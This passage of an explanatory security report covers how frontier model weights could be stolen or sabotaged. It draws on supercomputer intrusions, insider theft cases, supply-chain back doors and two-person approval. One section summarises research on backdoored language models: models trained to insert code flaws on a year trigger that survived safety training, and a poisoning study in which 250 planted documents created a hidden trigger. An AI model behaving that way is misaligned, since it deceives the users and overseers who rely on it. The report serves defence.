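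A company can reduce this risk by keeping the signing key in hardware, replacing it regularly, and requiring a separate login for the weights. Isambard-AI similarly uses a different identity provider for administrators than for researchers. No administrator has root access to everything, and each service has its own permissions. The many divisions add complexity, and the team admits that they can be confusing.

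### What two-person approval adds

Some attackers steal a session token instead of a login. A website gives this token to an employee's browser after she logs in, so that she doesn't have to log in again for every page. Anyone who copies the token can take over her session without going through the login checks. The files stolen from Okta contained session tokens, and the intruder used them to hijack sessions at five of Okta's customers. A company can shorten sessions or tie them to one laptop, but malicious software on that laptop can still use the session while she works. Login checks also don't stop an employee who is willing to steal the weights, because she passes them with her own login.

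Two-person approval defends against both. An employee requests access to particular weights and gives a reason. If a colleague approves the request, the system opens access for a limited time and records who approved it. A thief with one stolen session can make a request but can't approve it.

The protection from requiring approval depends on who can approve. In the earlier example of 50 accounts with a 2 per cent risk each, an attacker had a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one. If any other account holder can approve a request, the attacker needs two accounts, and the chance falls to 26 per cent. If the approver must come from a separate group of five, the attacker needs one of those five and one of the other 45, and the chance falls to about 6 per cent. These figures assume that accounts are compromised independently, and they ignore the risk that an approver says yes without reading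 the request. Having an AI agent approve requests from another copy of the same model would defeat the purpose, since one trick could fool both.

Approvers would be more likely to approve requests carelessly if they received too many. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require free access to the whole weights file, so a company can offer "copy-resistant interfaces" instead. A researcher could then run experiments through a service that loads the weights without giving the researcher a copy. Only a few people would need to read the file directly, so an approver would have time to ask why each of them needed it.

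Two-person approval is harder to apply when software needs the weights. Machines that serve customers load the weights automatically each time they start, and no company could have two people approve every restart. A company can instead require a second person to approve changes to the code those machines run. But an intruder who gains root access on one of the machines can still read the weights from its memory without making a request, and an administrator who can rewrite the approval system can approve anything.

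OpenAI and Anthropic both say they use some form of two-party authorisation. OpenAI applies it to the storage that holds its weights, and Anthropic listed it for access to weights among its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Neither appears to have published how many requests it receives or refuses, which would help show whether approvers actually check the requests. Anthropic's protections aren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders, so the company evidently doesn't expect a second person's approval to stop every employee who has access.

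## Which routes to the weights does the supercomputing record leave out?

In the supercomputer intrusions of 2003–2005, 2020 and 2026, the intruders came in over a network. Someone who wants model weights could also bribe an employee, tamper with a supplier's product or walk into the building. RAND lists 38 methods of getting at weights, in nine categories.

The table shows how well the supercomputing record covers each category. It draws on the cases already described and on a study of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. That study, *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed the centre's own reports on 227 successful attacks between 2002 and 2022.

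| RAND's category (number of methods) | In the supercomputing record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Well represented | Local flaws gave root access in 2003–2005, and an unidentified flaw did in 2020 |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Well represented | Intruders used or collected users' credentials in all three main cases, and stolen accounts were the most common way in at NCSA |
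| Undermining the access control system (4) | Thinly represented | Intruders altered SSH programs, but only after they had root access |
| Bypassing the security system (3) | Well represented | A combination of settings at Fugaku; a database account without a password at NCSA in 2021 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Absent | The centres had no secret model for outsiders to question |
| Isolated networks, leaked signals and wiretaps (3) | Absent | No reported case at a supercomputing centre |
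| Physical access (7) | Absent | No reported case |
| Supply chain (3) | Thinly represented | The SolarWinds code reached business networks at laboratories that own supercomputers, but no known supercomputer |
| Human intelligence (5) | Thinly represented | A few employees mined cryptocurrency; no known case of recruitment or blackmail |

The three well-represented categories contain 11 of the 38 methods. RAND's experts mostly agreed about how feasible the methods in the first four rows were. They disagreed widely about suppliers, physical access, isolated networks and recruited staff. The main thing they agreed on about AI-specific attacks was that nobody could be sure. Expert opinion is therefore least settled where the supercomputing record contains little or no evidence.

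### Recruited and coerced employees

*Credential wars* (Krous and Sharma, 2011) studied SSH credential theft in NCSA data and found no sign of an actual insider. Spies have little reason to recruit insiders at an academic centre. As NCSA staff put it, such centres "don't deal in money or government secrets" and usually publish their work, although NCSA also runs some military applications.

The best-documented insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that prosecutors said he stole information about the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models. He began while a young Chinese technology company was courting him. Information Age's *Google engineer guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that he copied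 more than 2,000 pages to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, two weeks before he resigned.

Google had given Ding access to the files, so he didn't need a stolen password or a software flaw. He sent them to Google's own cloud service, which might well have been on a list of permitted destinations. As plain text, 2,000 pages are about 6 megabytes, which would take six seconds to send under the 1-megabyte-per-second egress limit, while a 2-terabyte weights file would take about 23 days. The case is therefore better evidence about the theft of methods than of weights. RAND considers methods harder to protect because so many people know them and so many documents describe them.

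In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* quotes a description of the theft as "a calculated breach of trust". But in August the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of economic espionage because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as writing that the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria also found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

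The theft convictions stand, and in September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has since sanctioned his business network. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

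Prosecutors couldn't prove that a named suspect meant to help a state, even with his files and an 11-day trial. Supercomputing centres with incomplete logs and no suspect have, unsurprisingly, not established a motive.

The evidence is firmer that a state has recruited staff at an American technology company. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said that a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, had looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts for the Saudis in 2015. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia before the FBI could arrest him. Both men used access that came with their jobs, as a recruited AI researcher would, although user records are much easier to take than a model.

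Coercion is harder to document, because a person who gives in to blackmail has good reason to keep quiet. RAND also warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations. A company there may have to hand over its weights if the state demands them.

### Tampered hardware and software

An AI cluster contains chips, network switches and thousands of software components that its owner didn't make. The malicious versions of LiteLLM and Axios in 2026 came from criminals or spies who had hijacked legitimate projects. A supplier can also be dishonest itself. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970 and read the messages of governments that used its products. Journalists didn't publish the full story until 2020.

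Spies can also alter equipment on its way to the customer. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe NSA staff who intercepted shipments of network equipment, added surveillance devices and sent the packages on. The evidence is weaker for Bloomberg's 2018 report that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on server boards made by Supermicro. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

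The supplier attack most relevant to both kinds of cluster came close to succeeding in 2024. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a compression library, then hid a back door in it. Some versions of Linux load this library into the SSH server, which supercomputers and AI clusters both use. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door because his test logins were taking half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

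If Freund had not found the back door, attackers could have used it to enter login nodes at both universities and AI companies. The two kinds of cluster are more alike in this respect than in motives or users. But an attacker with such a back door would have to choose where to use it, since each use risks discovery. A supercomputing centre would be a poor choice for someone who wanted model weights, so its logs might show no intrusion even while the attack worked elsewhere.

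### Physical access

RAND's category of physical attacks ranges from leaving a small device in an office to an armed break-in or a military takeover. An attacker would have little reason to try any of these at an academic centre, where thousands of people can log in from home. Model weights are a better reason to take the risk, especially if an egress limit makes copying them over the network too slow.

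States do send people to get close to a network. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with a car full of equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks. The case is evidence of what an intelligence service will attempt, but the target was an international body, so it is not evidence of how well the service would do at a guarded data centre.

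Physical attacks don't always require a state's resources. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Many people have a legitimate reason to be near AI hardware, including builders, cleaners and technicians who replace broken parts. A large cluster constantly needs repairs, and a company that rents machines from a provider doesn't choose who does them.

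### The model's own interface

Besides distillation, which copies some of a model's abilities, RAND lists model extraction, which means working out the weights themselves from the model's answers.

Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities showed in 2024 that part of this is possible by recovering one complete layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 in fees. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. One layer isn't enough to run a model, and nobody has publicly extracted a whole frontier model this way. Still, no supercomputing centre has had to consider this kind of leak.

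RAND's list also includes requests that cause a model to run harmful code on its owner's machines. The supercomputing record leaves out this first step but is useful for what follows, because once the code runs, the attacker is in much the same position as an intruder with an ordinary account on a supercomputer.

### Altering a model instead of stealing it

RAND limited its report to theft and left out attacks on a model's integrity. A saboteur wants the owner to keep using and trusting the model, and might change the weights, training data or training code so that, for example, it writes insecure software for one customer but behaves normally for everyone else.

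Laboratory experiments suggest this could work. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Later safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents were enough to give models of several sizes a hidden trigger. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

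In at least one real case, an insider sabotaged AI training. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's training runs. It said its commercial models were unaffected and that reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. The intern seems to have disrupted colleagues' work, which people notice sooner or later, whereas a spy would want the training to look successful.

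Stuxnet, a malicious program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is a better example of hidden sabotage. It changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. The plant's control network was isolated from the internet. Researchers identified the program in 2010, after it had spread beyond its target.

Supercomputer intruders have altered software too, including SSH programs in 2003–2005 and scripts on Fugaku's servers. As far as anyone knows, they did it to keep their access or collect credentials. No centre has reported an intruder changing a scientific result, but a centre would probably find out only if the result looked wrong and someone repeated the calculation.

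An egress limit does not prevent sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't need to move anything large out of the cluster. A company can record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and check it each time a machine loads them. This detects later changes, but if somebody tampered with the training data, the fingerprint will match the sabotaged model. The company therefore also has to control who can change the data and code, and require a second person to approve changes as well as access.

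### Why silence is weak evidence

Mining is usually easier to notice than a quick theft. Suppose that centres discover 80 per cent of mining intrusions and 10 per cent of quiet thefts. These rates and the numbers of known cases in the table are invented.

| Type of intrusion | Known cases | Share discovered | Real cases implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 90 | 80% | About 112 |
| Quiet theft | 10 | 10% | 100 |

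Mining accounts for 90 per cent of known cases but only about 53 per cent of all cases. If victims disclosed only half of the thefts they discovered, the 10 known thefts would imply 200 in total, and theft would be more common than mining.

This correction can't produce an estimate for a route with no known cases, because zero divided by any rate is still zero. It is more useful to ask how likely thefts would be to go unnoticed. If each theft had a 10 per cent chance of discovery, ten thefts would all go unnoticed about 35 per cent of the time. So the absence of a confirmed theft of frontier weights is compatible with several having happened, though it is no evidence that any did. An armed break-in at a data centre would be almost impossible to miss, so the absence of known cases is stronger evidence that none has happened.

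Nobody can measure the real discovery rates, but NCSA's data give some idea of which attacks are hard to notice. Yang and colleagues compared the centre's network alerts with 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Network monitoring raised no useful alert for four of them, and staff learned of these from the account owners or from other people and tools. In two of the four, intruders stole small amounts of data, such as credentials and meeting notes. In another, the intruder used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency. The centre then added a rule to detect mining, which later caught someone mining with an internal account.

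The record is imbalanced partly because staff write detection rules for the attacks they have found, and those rules find more attacks of the same type. *Security Testbed for Preempting Attacks against Supercomputing Infrastructure* (Cao, Kalbarczyk and Iyer, 2024) reports that one sequence of steps, first seen at NCSA in 2002, appeared in about 60 per cent of more than 200 past incidents. The paper acknowledges that a warning system built on such patterns can't stop an insider who does the damage in a single step.

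NCSA detected 66 per cent of the attacks in the study on the day they began. But somebody eventually found all 227 attacks, so this figure measures how fast the centre found them and leaves out any it missed. The reports give a start time for only 54 per cent, and the rest may include some of the slowest discoveries. The researchers also couldn't explain 3.4 million alerts, nearly a quarter of the total from late 2020 to mid-2022, and accept that some may come from attacks the centre missed.

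*Analysis of security data from a large computing organization* (Sharma, Kalbarczyk and colleagues, 2011) had earlier examined incidents that NCSA's monitoring tools missed, but it has the same limit, because somebody had to notice those incidents in another way. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, intruders who use stolen credentials are frequently discovered in the final stage of the attack, when they leak data or interrupt a service. An intruder who causes no visible trouble at that stage might never appear in the data.

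RAND reached a similar conclusion about states. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. These experts can't publish their evidence, and their work may make them too quick to suspect spying, but the claim fits what outsiders know about how long such operations can last.

### Where to look for better evidence

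Chip makers hold designs that are expensive to create and useful to foreign rivals, so they are a closer match for AI companies than universities are. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in 2023 that a hacking group linked to China had been inside the network of NXP, a large Dutch chip maker, from late 2017 to early 2020. The intruders started with employees' accounts and looked for chip designs. Insiders have stolen from chip makers too. The Taiwanese company UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 to trade secret theft involving engineers who had come from its American rival Micron. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* describes a smaller recent case in which a man working in Arizona admitted conspiring to steal semiconductor design data.

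The comparison with chip design theft works well for thieves' motives and their use of employees, but less well for what happens after the theft. A stolen chip design is of limited use without a factory that can make the chip, while a thief can run stolen weights on processors already on sale. Chip makers may therefore face fewer kinds of thief than AI companies.

Defence firms provide the best evidence of how determined states attack. In 2011 intruders broke into RSA, which made login tokens for other organisations, and Lockheed Martin soon faced an attack that used the stolen information. Lockheed said it had stopped the attack. Insiders also threaten this industry. The US Department of Justice announced a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, an engineer who had transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company near Los Angeles, including some on technology for detecting nuclear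 missile launches.

Defence firms vet many of their staff and get help from government investigators, which AI companies mostly lack. The same theft might be easier at an AI company and less likely to be discovered. A count of defence cases is therefore more useful for identifying the routes spies take than for estimating how often they would succeed against an AI company.

Intrusions into cloud and IT service providers are the closest comparison for the supplier route. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men over the Cloud Hopper campaign, whose operators broke into companies that manage other companies' computers and used that access to reach the customers. An AI company that rents its processors depends on a provider in the same way, so the entry and spread stages of an attack should be almost the same. The exit stage is different because the Cloud Hopper intruders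 could take a few documents at a time, whereas part of a weights file is seldom worth much without the rest.
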